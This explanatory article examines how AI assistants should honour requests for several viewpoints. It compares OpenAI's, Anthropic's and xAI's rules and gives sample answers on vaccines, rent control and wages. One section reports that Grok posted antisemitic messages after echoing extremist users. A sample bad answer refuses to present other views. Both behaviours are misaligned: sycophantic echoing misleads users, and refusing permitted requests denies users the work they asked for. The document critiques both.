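A new section covers context, including memories from earlier conversations. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. Unlike a custom instruction, which comes from the user, a note in the model's memory that someone "seems skeptical of vaccines" is an inference, and it would be a bad reason to give the skeptical case more space.

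In one of the new examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model violates the rules if it places the order at once, which ignores the earlier request, or if it refuses outright, which gives that request too much weight. The approved reply is to ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

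Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has followed the Spec through several editions, considers the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same reply. Such examples don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict.

The criticism is partly right even about the lava cake example. The new request there openly contradicts the old one, and a short question easily resolves the conflict. An example in which a user with a standing request for equal space asks about vaccines would be more useful, because that user hasn't contradicted anything, and a model that asked for confirmation before every factual answer would soon be unbearable.

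Mowshowitz's post, which draws on a comparison of the two texts, has sections on sycophancy, lying and picking a side, so OpenAI has probably edited some of the rules whose 2025 wording appears above. He reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged, that users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and that the list of red-line principles, which includes the commitment on customization, is the same. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

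### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution contains few rules that a user can switch on and off. Anthropic mostly explains what it wants Claude to care about and why, and expects the model to work out the rest.

Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed, like a judge, mediator or civil servant, who all serve people on different sides of deep divisions. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. It should be willing to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in words its supporters would accept as their own.

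The comparison leaves some room for interpretation, because a judge, unlike a mediator, delivers a verdict. Anthropic limits this by adding that none of it permits "false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths". Claude should be reticent mainly on questions where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

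Anthropic's rules are more direct than OpenAI's about how to handle a plain request for several viewpoints. Under them, Claude should fairly describe the belief that vaccines cause autism and say that it is wrong. On minimum wages, where the evidence is ambiguous, Claude can report the disagreement without choosing a side.

The passage most relevant to a user's request for equal space and no verdict distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a speaker's own claim that something is true. An assertion is performative when both parties understand that it does not express the speaker's own view, as in a persuasive essay or a list of counterarguments that the user requested. Anthropic's honesty standards apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can argue a side it rejects without lying.

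Most of a two-sided reply can be performative in this sense. If the user asked for each side's case, they will understand that a section headed "The case for a link" is advocacy. But if Claude wrote "Researchers remain divided on this question" outside those sections, it would be making its own claim about the world, and the claim would be false. Claude can therefore give equal space to a weak position as long as it never vouches for that position or suggests that the two sides are equally strong.

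Claude's constitution doesn't fully settle whether Claude may answer without saying which view the evidence favors. Claude may decline to give an opinion, and other considerations can outweigh its default of sharing relevant information. But Claude should also avoid creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements, and giving each view an equal section without further comment might do that. The constitution treats honesty as very nearly an absolute limit. Users' instructions don't change the standards that apply to Claude, but they supply context that can change which reply is best. So an OpenAI user can, at least on paper, waive the honesty rule with an explicit instruction, while a Claude user can only change the circumstances in which Claude applies it.

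### Grok's prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made the model bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A prompt is much shorter than a model spec and usually gives no reasons. It also reveals little about what the company rewarded in training. On the other hand, it is text that the model actually receives.

The May 2025 prompt for Grok's replies on X described the model as extremely skeptical and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". It named truth-seeking and neutrality as the model's core beliefs but didn't explain what to do when a true answer looks partisan. Later prompts that year told Grok to search for sources representing all parties to a controversy and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Such a search would turn up a good range of opinion on rent control,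 but on vaccines it would give the model sources much more evenly divided than the research.

A July 2025 prompt also instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages, and xAI removed the line. xAI put much of the blame on other instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Grok had echoed extremist users to be engaging. The instruction about tone had made Grok sycophantic, which changed what it presented as true.

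A 2025 instruction allows Grok to ignore a user's restrictions if a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan response, and to look for a truth-seeking, nonpartisan answer instead. A request for equal space and no verdict on rent control could count as forcing a format, which would let Grok disregard it. The same request on vaccines and autism probably would not qualify, because that question is factual. This is backwards, since equal space does the least damage on questions of value.

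### The US executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly regulate the ChatGPT or Claude that private customers use. But developers that sell to both markets have a reason to take it into account.

The first of the order's two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of ideological dogmas (the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers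 unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The order's exception for user-prompted judgments applies only to neutrality, so a user can ask for a partisan essay, but nothing in the order lets a user waive truthfulness on a factual question. In OpenAI's Spec, by contrast, objectivity and honesty have the same level of authority. The difference may not matter much when a user asks for equal space and no verdict, because every sentence of a reply can be truthful without the reply giving a verdict.

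The order doesn't explain what to do when denying a scientific finding becomes part of one party's identity. Stating the finding plainly is then truthful but may look partisan. An official could also use the order's wording on contradictory information to argue that the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism is a reason for a model to express uncertainty. The better reading is that the contradictory information must be "reliable," and the page isn't.

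In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and to obtain basic materials from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, including system prompts and bias test results. The guidance mostly concerns disclosure and contains no formula for weighing a minority view. The order itself allows vendors to disclose a model's ideological judgments by sharing its prompt or specification, so a document like the Model Spec can also serve as evidence of compliance.

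### How well the rules determine an answer

People can read the same rule in different ways, so researchers have tested whether models trained on such rules behave alike. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as business effectiveness and social equity. Some queries were neutral and others leaned toward one of the values. They sent the queries to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each reply favored each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 queries.

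The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Queries on which the five disagreed strongly were 5 to 13 times as likely to produce frequent violations of the Spec. Models that share a spec can disagree because they were trained differently, but here the disagreement also pointed to places where the Spec was contradictory or vague. For example, the researchers describe a conflict between the advice to assume good intentions and the rules on safety.

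Those headline figures cover the whole Spec and don't isolate the rule on objectivity. The study also came out shortly before the October 2025 edition, so it tested an earlier text. Its method would still suit the objectivity rule well, because a request for equal space on a settled question also forces a choice between two values: the user's control over the reply and an accurate picture of the evidence.

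Three language models graded each reply for compliance with the Spec. They agreed only moderately, and some disagreements arose because they interpreted the same principle differently. The graders had the Spec's text and were judging a finished reply. A model that must write the reply using only its training and one sentence from the user has a harder task and will probably be no more consistent.

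## How far should the user's instruction be followed?

Under the published rules, users have a lot of control over how an assistant presents a question, but much less over whether it describes the evidence accurately. Whether that is the right limit depends partly on arguments that long predate chatbots.

### The case for following it fully

An adult who asks for several viewpoints has chosen what to read. An assistant that gives them less, in case they draw the wrong conclusion, is trying to manage them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also raises a concern about the company's own power, since training models to obey only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses the freedom to explore and debate any topic, however controversial.

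This argument is a strong reason to let users decide which views they see, but a weaker reason to hide how well supported those views are, because people can only choose well if they know what they are choosing between. For example, a user who asks for equal space because they mistakenly think doctors are divided hasn't agreed to be misled about what doctors believe.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing the other side. He argued that people who refuse to hear an opinion because they are sure it is false assume they cannot be wrong. Every age has been sure of things that later ages found absurd. A model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed some of our current mistakes, and it adds others of its own.

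Mill saw a great difference between presuming an opinion is true because it has survived every challenge and assuming it is true in order to prevent a challenge. An assistant does the first when it sets out the case for a link between vaccines and autism, then says that the evidence is against it. Leaving the case out is closer to the second, although it silences nobody, since the user can find the argument elsewhere. Mill's argument that any opinion may be wrong is therefore a good reason to include the weak view, but not to withhold a verdict.

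Mill also thought people should hear false opinions even when the accepted one is true. In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he wrote that people who cannot answer the other side have no grounds for preferring their own. He made an exception for mathematics, where nothing can be said for the wrong answer, but not for natural science, where someone has to show why each rival explanation fails. By that standard, a user who believes vaccines are safe only because an assistant said so doesn't understand the matter very well, and might have no reply to a neighbor who brings up Andrew Wakefield's paper.

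Mill wanted learners to hear opposing arguments from people who believed them, and he complained about teachers who presented those arguments together with refutations. An assistant that corrects every skeptical claim as it goes along does the same thing. It could instead set out the whole case in words its supporters would accept before answering it, or point the user to the supporters' own writing. Where real opponents had disappeared, Mill wanted teachers to find some "contrivance" that would press the difficulties on a student as a committed opponent would, and an assistant could do this well.

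The last argument concerns scale. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong verdict on 2 percent of questions. If 1,000 people each consulted a different adviser with the same error rate, and the advisers erred independently, about 20 people would be wrong on any given question and the rest could correct them. If all 1,000 consult the same assistant and get the same verdicts, they are all wrong together on two questions out of 100. The average number of errors is the same, but no one in the group has the right answer to correct the others. OpenAI says that AI tools increasingly shape public discussion, and calls the free exchange of perspectives necessary for progress.

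Mill thought that people would and should stop disputing more and more questions as knowledge grew, but he warned that this was dangerous when the accepted opinion was wrong. Giving opposing views equal space is a poor protection against that danger, because an assistant that always did this would spread the false belief that experts are divided about everything. It is better to give the dissenting view along with the reasons for the verdict against it, so that a reader who spots a flaw can point it out.

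Some members of the public have also asked for many-sided answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited a roughly representative sample of American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers divided the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement could pass only if roughly 72 percent or more of each group agreed with it.

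Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 resulting rules. One favors "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", and another favors acknowledging more than one correct answer. But the participants also wanted responses to be as truthful as possible, to stick to facts over opinion and to avoid endorsing misinformation. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between the rules.

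When asked whether the moon landing was faked, a model trained on these public rules explained at length why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real. A model trained on Anthropic's own rules refused to answer. However, the model trained on the public rules seemed to decline political questions more often. One reply is thin evidence, and no user had asked for equal space, but it shows that a model trained to reflect all sides can still answer a factual question plainly.

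### The case for limits

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a speaker can convey something false without saying anything false. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison may be true, but it suggests that the friend is dishonest. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature. It arises because listeners expect speakers to be relevant and as informative as the conversation requires, and look for an explanation when a remark seems to fall short.

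Another of his examples is closer to the assistant's situation. Two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. "Somewhere in the South of France" is too vague to help with the route, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. A reader can reason in much the same way about a two-sided reply:

1. I asked whether vaccines cause autism, and the assistant gave me 200 words for each side.
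2. If one side had far better evidence, that would be the most useful thing to tell me, and the assistant would probably know.
3. It didn't tell me.
4. So the evidence must be fairly even.

The reasoning is sensible and every sentence in the reply may be true, yet the conclusion is false.

Grice also described ways to avoid this. Speakers who quietly give less than listeners expect are liable to mislead them, but they can instead opt out openly by saying that they won't go further. They can also cancel an implicature by adding a clause. For example, an assistant could say that the two sections are the same length only because the user asked for that. This is honest but may not fully work, since the comments in Koehler's experiments misled even people who knew how he had chosen them.

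Even a reader who draws no conclusion from the layout may be unable to judge the arguments. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, which only someone with training can assess. A parent may read that one study adjusted for how often families visit a doctor and another did not, but be unable to tell whether this matters. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees that laypeople who try to settle such an issue for themselves are very unlikely to succeed.

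Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson decide which of the two experts to trust:

- the arguments that the two experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- their credentials, and what others think of their competence
- their interests and biases
- their past records

A list of arguments for each side gives the reader only the arguments, and not in their most useful form. Goldman thought a layperson could learn from watching two experts debate, because an expert who answers every point while the other answers none probably knows more. The reader loses this clue when the arguments are in two lists, since neither side answers the other. The assistant also writes both lists equally fluently, which makes the weak case sound as well informed as the strong one.

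The other kinds of evidence are often easier to check. A parent who can't evaluate Wakefield's statistics can still find out that the journal retracted his paper, that he had received money from lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers, and that British regulators later struck him off the medical register. The number of experts on each side can also help, though Goldman warned that a guru's followers add nothing if they just repeat the guru's beliefs. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. This dispute matters little for vaccines, because research groups in several countries have collected their own data.

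Goldman's problem also applies to the assistant, since a user who can't judge between two experts can't easily judge the assistant's verdict on them. So a bare "no" isn't enough either, because the user needs reasons they can check without trusting the assistant.

### Six versions of the request

How much weight an instruction deserves depends on who gave it, what they knew and who bears the consequences.

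Someone who wrote "Give me several viewpoints on every question and treat them fairly" months ago probably wasn't thinking about vaccines, just as someone who asks a house-sitter to water all the plants every day may not have considered the cactus. The assistant should still include several views, because the user clearly asked for them. But a standing instruction like this is weak evidence that the user would want a question about vaccines to look open.

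**Requests about a specific question.** If the user types "Give me both sides on vaccines and autism, at equal length", they clearly want equal length, and the assistant should provide it. But the request doesn't show that they know how lopsided the evidence is, and it may suggest that they don't, since people often ask for both sides because they assume both are good. A specific request therefore gives the user more say over the form of the reply, but not over what it implies about the evidence.

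If a user says **"Do not tell me who is right,"** the assistant should leave out the verdict but keep the main findings, in line with the stricter reading of OpenAI's honesty rule. In Grice's terms, the assistant is opting out at the user's request, so the user won't mistake its silence for ignorance. But the user still doesn't know whether the verdict would be close, so the assistant shouldn't write anything that makes it look close. A teacher who wants students to work out the answer from two written cases needs the findings even more than most users do.

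A debate student who has to argue that vaccines cause autism needs the best available case. The assistant can write it without adding a verdict or the opposing side, because everyone involved knows it is advocacy. But it still shouldn't invent evidence or present a retracted paper as sound. Mill considered suppressing facts and misstating the case among the gravest offenses in argument. Doing so here would also prepare the student badly, because a prepared opponent will know about the retraction. A list of likely rebuttals would help the student more than a warning about misinformation.

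Sometimes the instruction comes from a developer, and the user can't see it. Suppose a parenting app tells the model to give both sides of every vaccine question equal space and never state a conclusion. OpenAI gives developers more authority than users, but the argument from autonomy doesn't apply here because the parent didn't choose this. The parent also can't know why the model gives no conclusion, so its silence is much more likely to mislead. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that an earlier edition of the Model Spec let developers override the defaults on objectivity but did not permit intentional deception. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers could not have a model pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The app can legitimately restrict what the assistant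 discusses, but the assistant should then say that it can't give a conclusion there and suggest asking a doctor, so that the parent knows to seek an answer elsewhere.

Suppose a user who has asked for no verdicts writes that their daughter's vaccination appointment is on Tuesday and they are thinking of cancelling. Mill meant his principle of liberty for adults, and thought that people who still need others to look after them should be protected even from their own actions. The daughter didn't agree to the instruction, and she is the one who could catch measles. The assistant should therefore depart from the request and say once, openly, that the evidence is strongly against a link between vaccines and autism. The decision remains the parent's, and if they reply that they have heard this before, the assistant needn't repeat it. It also shouldn't assume that everyone who asks about vaccines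 is deciding for a child.

### Who controls what

These cases suggest a compromise in which the user chooses which views appear and in what form, while the assistant stays accurate about how much support each has. Users know better than anyone else whether they want a table, a debate or the strongest case for an unpopular view, but they don't have the same authority on what the studies found.

Format is supposed to be the user's choice, but it also affects what a response implies about the evidence. Two sections of equal length, for example, suggest that two views have equal support. The assistant can keep the sections equal and say which view the evidence favors, which usually takes one sentence.

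"Accurate" can also mean either that the assistant states and suggests nothing false about the support for a view or, more strictly, that it says where the evidence stands as well. The stricter standard is the better default on settled questions, since most users who ask for several viewpoints haven't asked the assistant to leave out which one is right. If a user does ask for that, the assistant can normally follow the weaker standard.

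The compromise changes the reply very little on open questions. A user who wants equal space for each side on whether a moderate minimum wage rise reduces employment will get a reply close to what the assistant should have written anyway. On rent control, the compromise applies only to the factual parts of the question.

### Is an unwanted verdict disobedience?

The most serious objection is that the compromise doesn't really follow the instruction. The user asked for viewpoints, and the assistant added its own, placed it above the others and called this accuracy. Someone who asks ten questions a day will get an unrequested verdict with every answer. After a while, this may feel like being lectured by a machine that won't present other views without adding its own judgment at the end.

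OpenAI has recognized the tension since its first Model Spec, whose defaults, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included both "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The public input exercise gives some evidence that plain answers can come with an unpleasant tone. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the model that defended the moon landing was also less polite and deferential, perhaps because its rules put less emphasis on avoiding condescension. The participants had also asked for responses unlikely to judge or condemn users.

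An ordinary request for several viewpoints doesn't forbid a verdict, so the assistant can give one without disobeying the user. If the user has forbidden a verdict, the assistant leaves it out unless someone else's health is at stake.

Another reply is that reporting evidence is different from lecturing. An assistant can say in one sentence that "studies of more than a million children found no link", which is a claim about vaccines. It can leave out "It's important not to fall for misinformation", because that is a comment about the user and assumes a fault they may not have. Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's current position to be that the model should warn people about a mistake and then let them make it, which also seems a reasonable limit here.

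Defenders of the compromise can also point out that withholding a verdict still influences readers. If Grice is right, many readers will infer something about the evidence from the omission, and on vaccines they will infer something false. Since the assistant will affect their views either way, it may as well give them an accurate picture of the evidence.

The assistant should warn that the evidence is lopsided only where it clearly is and the reply would otherwise mislead. An unwanted warning takes two seconds to read, while a missing one could leave a child unvaccinated. But that comparison would justify a warning on almost every reply, and users who see warnings everywhere stop reading them. A user who already knows the evidence and says so won't be misled, so the assistant should give them the two sides without the warning, even on vaccines.

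## What does a good answer look like?

If a user gives the custom instruction "Give me several viewpoints on every question and treat them fairly", good replies about vaccines, rent control and minimum wages should look quite different from one another. The sample answers below, good and bad, were written for this reference and don't come from a real model.

### Vaccines and autism

A good sample answer to "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" might be:

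> No, studies of more than a million children have found no link between vaccines and autism. The fear spread after a 1998 paper about 12 children, which the journal later retracted, but people believe in a link for several reasons. Some parents watched their child stop talking soon after a measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) shot, and they are describing something real. Clear signs of autism often appear in the second year of life, around the age when children get that shot, but children who never have it develop autism just as often. Others suspect an ingredient. By 2001, American manufacturers had taken the mercury-based preservative thimerosal out of nearly all routine childhood vaccines, and autism diagnoses kept rising. A 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children found no link with aluminum either. Others distrust the people giving the advice. In 1955, faulty batches of polio vaccine paralyzed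 American children, and in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies haven't ruled out a link, although the research hadn't changed. It's reasonable to want independent checks, and researchers in several countries have done them. Specialists who agree that vaccines don't cause autism still disagree about why diagnoses have risen so much and whether every newborn needs a hepatitis B shot. Governments also differ on whether to require vaccination. France requires it for children in nurseries and schools, while Britain relies on persuasion.

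A good response gives its conclusion first, so someone who reads only one line still gets it. OpenAI (2025) recommended this order in its Model Spec. If a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the model should give its estimate of about 100 and then the assumptions behind it.

The next three paragraphs group people by their reasons. A heading such as "The anti-vaccine view" would lump together a parent who saw something alarming, someone who has read about mercury and someone who distrusts the government. No single reply would answer all three.

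Each claim is followed by a fact the reader can check. The paragraph about parents also starts by granting what is true. OpenAI does this in an example where a user doubts that the Earth is round because the horizon looks flat. In the approved reply, the assistant agrees that it looks flat from the ground, explains why, and notes that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. OpenAI labels another reply a violation because it apologizes and calls the belief a misconception.

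A good answer includes the 1955 accident and the CDC's new wording, even though both seem to help the weaker side. A distrustful reader may already know about them and would notice if they were missing.

### Variety within a settled question

The last paragraph of the sample best satisfies the request for several viewpoints. Nobody knows exactly how much of the rise in autism diagnoses comes from wider definitions and better detection. American pediatricians recommend a hepatitis B shot for every newborn, while Britain gives one at birth only to babies at higher risk. Informed people disagree on both questions, and any of their positions might turn out to be right. Adding another discredited theory about vaccine ingredients would make the list longer without giving the user anything likely to be true.

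Settled questions often still involve a variety of viewpoints. Specialists may accept a finding but disagree about its causes or what to study next. People who reject it may have reasons for distrust that deserve an answer, even though their conclusion is wrong. And people who agree on the facts can want different policies, as France and Britain do on vaccine mandates. A user preparing for a debate on mandates would learn more from those policy differences than from the claim that vaccines cause autism.

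An assistant can also use this variety to avoid the question. Someone who asks about autism and gets four opinions on school mandates hasn't had an answer, so the reply should still describe the belief that vaccines cause it. It should also make clear that the other disagreements are about other questions. The sample does this with the words "Specialists who agree that vaccines don't cause autism". Without them, a hurried reader might assume that the specialists disagree about autism.

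Some questions leave almost no room for different viewpoints. For example, water boils at 100°C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain, and an assistant would have to invent a second viewpoint on that.

### Rent control

A sample answer to "Does rent control make housing more affordable?" could separate the findings from the values:

> It depends on whose housing you mean. Most studies find that rent control lowers rents in the apartments it covers, and it helps tenants stay in them. Most also find that it reduces the supply of rental housing. After San Francisco extended rent control in 1994, affected landlords cut the rental housing they offered by 15 percent, which probably raised rents across the city. Milder rules may have smaller benefits and smaller harms.
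>
> People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether the trade is worth it:
>
> - People build their work, friendships and children's schooling around an address. A rent increase shouldn't be able to undo all that in a month, and a newcomer who has to look elsewhere loses less than a family that has to leave.
> - A city should also be open to people who haven't arrived yet. Rent control favors whoever got there first, and those it shuts out can't vote there.
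> - If the public wants to help tenants, the public should pay. Rent control charges the building's owner and can help a rich tenant as much as a poor one. Tax-funded housing vouchers would share the cost and go to people who need them.
> - Owners should be free to set a price, and tenants free to refuse it. A high price alone isn't enough reason for the government to step in.

The assistant states the findings in its own voice because the evidence supports them. It writes each value position as a supporter would, without adding "some argue" to every sentence, since the line above the list already shows that these are other people's views.

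A reader could hold any of the four positions while accepting all the findings. The best case for protecting tenants is that keeping people in their homes matters more than the fall in supply. A weaker answer would give tenants' advocates only the claim that rent control lowers rents, then rebut it with the studies on supply. The answer gives the four positions similar amounts of space, which is fair here because no study can show that one is better than another.

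OpenAI's examples show how easily an answer can favor one set of values. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the rejected reply gives only reasons to adopt, and OpenAI objects that its moralistic tone might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder. Another example is about whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The approved reply is balanced, but it mixes predictions about investment with claims about fairness and mentions only at the end that values are involved. If it separated the predictions from the claims about fairness from the start, readers could more easily tell which parts a study might settle.

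Values can never be separated perfectly from facts. The voucher position, for example, includes the factual claim that vouchers go to people who need them. The assistant should be ready to support that claim, since landlords sometimes turn voucher holders away.

### Minimum wages

On "Do minimum wage rises reduce employment?", a sample answer can describe the dispute without choosing a winner:

> Economists disagree about whether moderate rises in the minimum wage reduce employment, and many say they are unsure. Some find little or no job loss. In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not, and found no fall in employment in New Jersey. One explanation is that many employers can pay workers less than they are worth to the business, so a higher minimum raises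 pay without making the job unprofitable. Other economists find job losses, mostly among teenagers and people with few skills. David Neumark and William Wascher studied the same increase using restaurants' payroll records and found that employment in New Jersey did fall relative to Pennsylvania. One explanation is that when labor costs more, employers hire fewer people, cut hours or buy machines. Much of the dispute is about which places make a fair comparison and which data to trust. Economists on both sides generally expect a greater risk to jobs from much larger rises.

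The sample gives the two positions about the same space and supports each with a study and an explanation. Both studies examined the same increase, so the user can see that economists may disagree about what happened as well as about theory. The older study comes first because the newer one responded to it.

The sample leaves out the headline figures from the two reviews of minimum wage studies because either one alone would suggest that one side is right. Giving both would mean explaining why they are compatible, which would take up a lot of a short reply.

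An answer can decline to choose a winner without treating every claim as equally good. The sample includes what both sides accept, and the words "at least for moderate rises" avoid implying that the effects of a $30 minimum wage are equally uncertain. It also expresses uncertainty in plain words, as OpenAI's 2025 Spec recommended unless someone asks for numbers. "A 50 percent chance of job losses" would sound more exact but explain less about why economists disagree.

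### Four bad answers to the vaccine question

The first bad answer uses equal columns:

| Vaccines may cause autism | Vaccines do not cause autism |
|---|---|
| Some parents noticed changes soon after a vaccination | Large studies have found no link |
| Some vaccines contain aluminum | Health agencies consider the ingredients safe |
| The CDC says studies haven't ruled out a link | The World Health Organization says there is no link |

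The table is badly misleading even though every cell is true. It gives one parent's memory the same space as a study of a million children, and it makes the two organizations in the last row seem equally credible. It also leaves no room to explain that signs of autism tend to appear around the age of the MMR shot. If the user wants a table, the assistant can keep the left column and use the right one for what researchers found when they tested each claim.

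The second is a refusal to give other views:

> Vaccines do not cause autism. I can't present other viewpoints on this topic because that would spread misinformation. Please talk to your doctor.

The first sentence is right, but the reply ignores the instruction and gives no reason to believe the answer. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", and a distrustful user would probably see it that way. Describing a false claim and explaining why it is false doesn't spread misinformation in any useful sense.

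A caricature of the minority view includes a second viewpoint, but not one its supporters would recognize:

> No. Some people believe in a link because a celebrity told them to, and no amount of evidence will change their minds.

A mother whose son stopped talking at 18 months would not recognize herself in this reply. It also leaves out her actual reason, so it can't address that reason.

The last bad answer puts a disclaimer on every paragraph:

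> Some parents noticed changes after a vaccination, but there is no scientific evidence for a link, and vaccines are safe and effective. Others worry about thimerosal, but there is no scientific evidence for this either, and a medical professional can advise anyone who is concerned.

The good answer also responds to every claim, but it gives a different fact each time, such as the year manufacturers removed thimerosal, whereas this one repeats its verdict. Deleting the second "However" sentence would lose almost no information. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warned that excessive disclaimers waste time and may seem condescending to users. OpenAI may have cut this warning when it shortened the style rules in 2026, but it is still good advice.

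### When to explain how the instruction was read

None of the good answers mentions the custom instruction. They usually don't need to, because the user can see that the reply gives several viewpoints. Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's current guidance as saying to integrate context silently or naturally when possible. If every reply explained what "fairly" means, the explanation would soon become another disclaimer.

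A one-sentence explanation is worth including when the user might otherwise think the assistant had missed or ignored their instruction. Suppose a developer has told an assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how many miles it is to the next town. The assistant can reply, "I can only use metric units here, but it's about 8 kilometers." The user learns why the answer isn't in miles and still gets a distance they can convert. The assistant doesn't need to apologize or describe its settings at length.

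The same approach works when the assistant includes several viewpoints on vaccines but gives them unequal support. It could add this sample sentence at the end:

> You asked me to treat the views fairly, which I took to mean judging them by the same standard. I can make the sections equal in length if you'd prefer.

OpenAI gives a similar example about popular colleges in Rochester. The approved reply assumes the user means Rochester, New York, answers, and invites a correction. Asking which Rochester before answering counts as a violation. A wrong guess about "fairly" is also easy to correct, so the assistant should answer first and let the user object.

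An assistant normally needs to say how it is reading "fairly" only once per conversation, ideally in the first reply where the two readings would produce noticeably different answers. The wage answer hardly needs this note because both readings lead to about the same reply. The answer about boiling water doesn't need it either, because few people would expect a second opinion.

If the user does object, the assistant can explain how to make the change last. In another of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides. The model explains that balance is its default, agrees to use the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation, and says the user can ask for the same in future ones. Similarly, a user who always wants sections of equal length could add that to their custom instructions, so that the assistant would know what they mean by "fairly".

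### "Now argue the other side as well as you can"

After reading the vaccine answer, the user might type this follow-up. It is a clear request for advocacy, and the assistant should make a real effort. The sample below gives the opening of such a speech, with a label before it and advice after it:

> Here is a debate speech for the side that says vaccines cause autism. It is advocacy, and my earlier answer still stands. "No randomized trial has ever tested whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Regulators have approved harmful vaccines before. In 1998 they approved one against rotavirus that caused bowel obstruction in some infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it the following year. Parents in many countries describe the same sudden change in their children. If they were describing any other product, we would demand answers." Your opponent will probably say that safety monitoring caught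 the rotavirus problem within about a year, even though it affected only around one infant in 10,000. Researchers also took the parents' reports seriously and studied more than a million children.

The speech is one-sided, but it doesn't invent evidence or cite the retracted paper. The advice at the end is more useful than a warning would be, because the rotavirus argument has a serious weakness. If monitoring can detect such a rare harm so quickly, it's harder to believe it missed a common one for decades.

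The label comes before the speech and outside the quotation marks, so the user can copy the speech without editing it. But people may later paste the speech somewhere without the label. The heading "Speech for the proposition" gives some protection, since a user would naturally copy it with the speech and it shows that the text argues for one side. Neither the label nor the heading will stop someone who wants to pass the speech off as a neutral summary.

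OpenAI labels advocacy differently across its examples. The argument for limiting buildings to three stories and the reply to a user who says "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." have no label. The argument that Stalin was a good leader opens by saying that aspects of his leadership could be seen as effective, "though not necessarily 'good' in a moral sense". The difference makes sense, since readers are unlikely to mistake an essay on building heights for a report of settled facts. But the Stalin introduction weakens the claim the user asked the model to defend, so a debater would have to cut it. A label separate from the argument would avoid weakening it.

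The assistant should use a similar scale. An essay for or against rent control needs only a title that shows which side it takes. An essay claiming that vaccines cause autism should also have a one-sentence label, particularly if the user asks for the essay at the start of a conversation. After the label, the assistant shouldn't interrupt the argument with corrections.

If the user then asks, "So is any of that true?", the assistant should stop arguing the case and go through the claims. Those about randomized trials and the rotavirus vaccine are true, and many parents have reported sudden changes, but none of this shows that vaccines cause autism.

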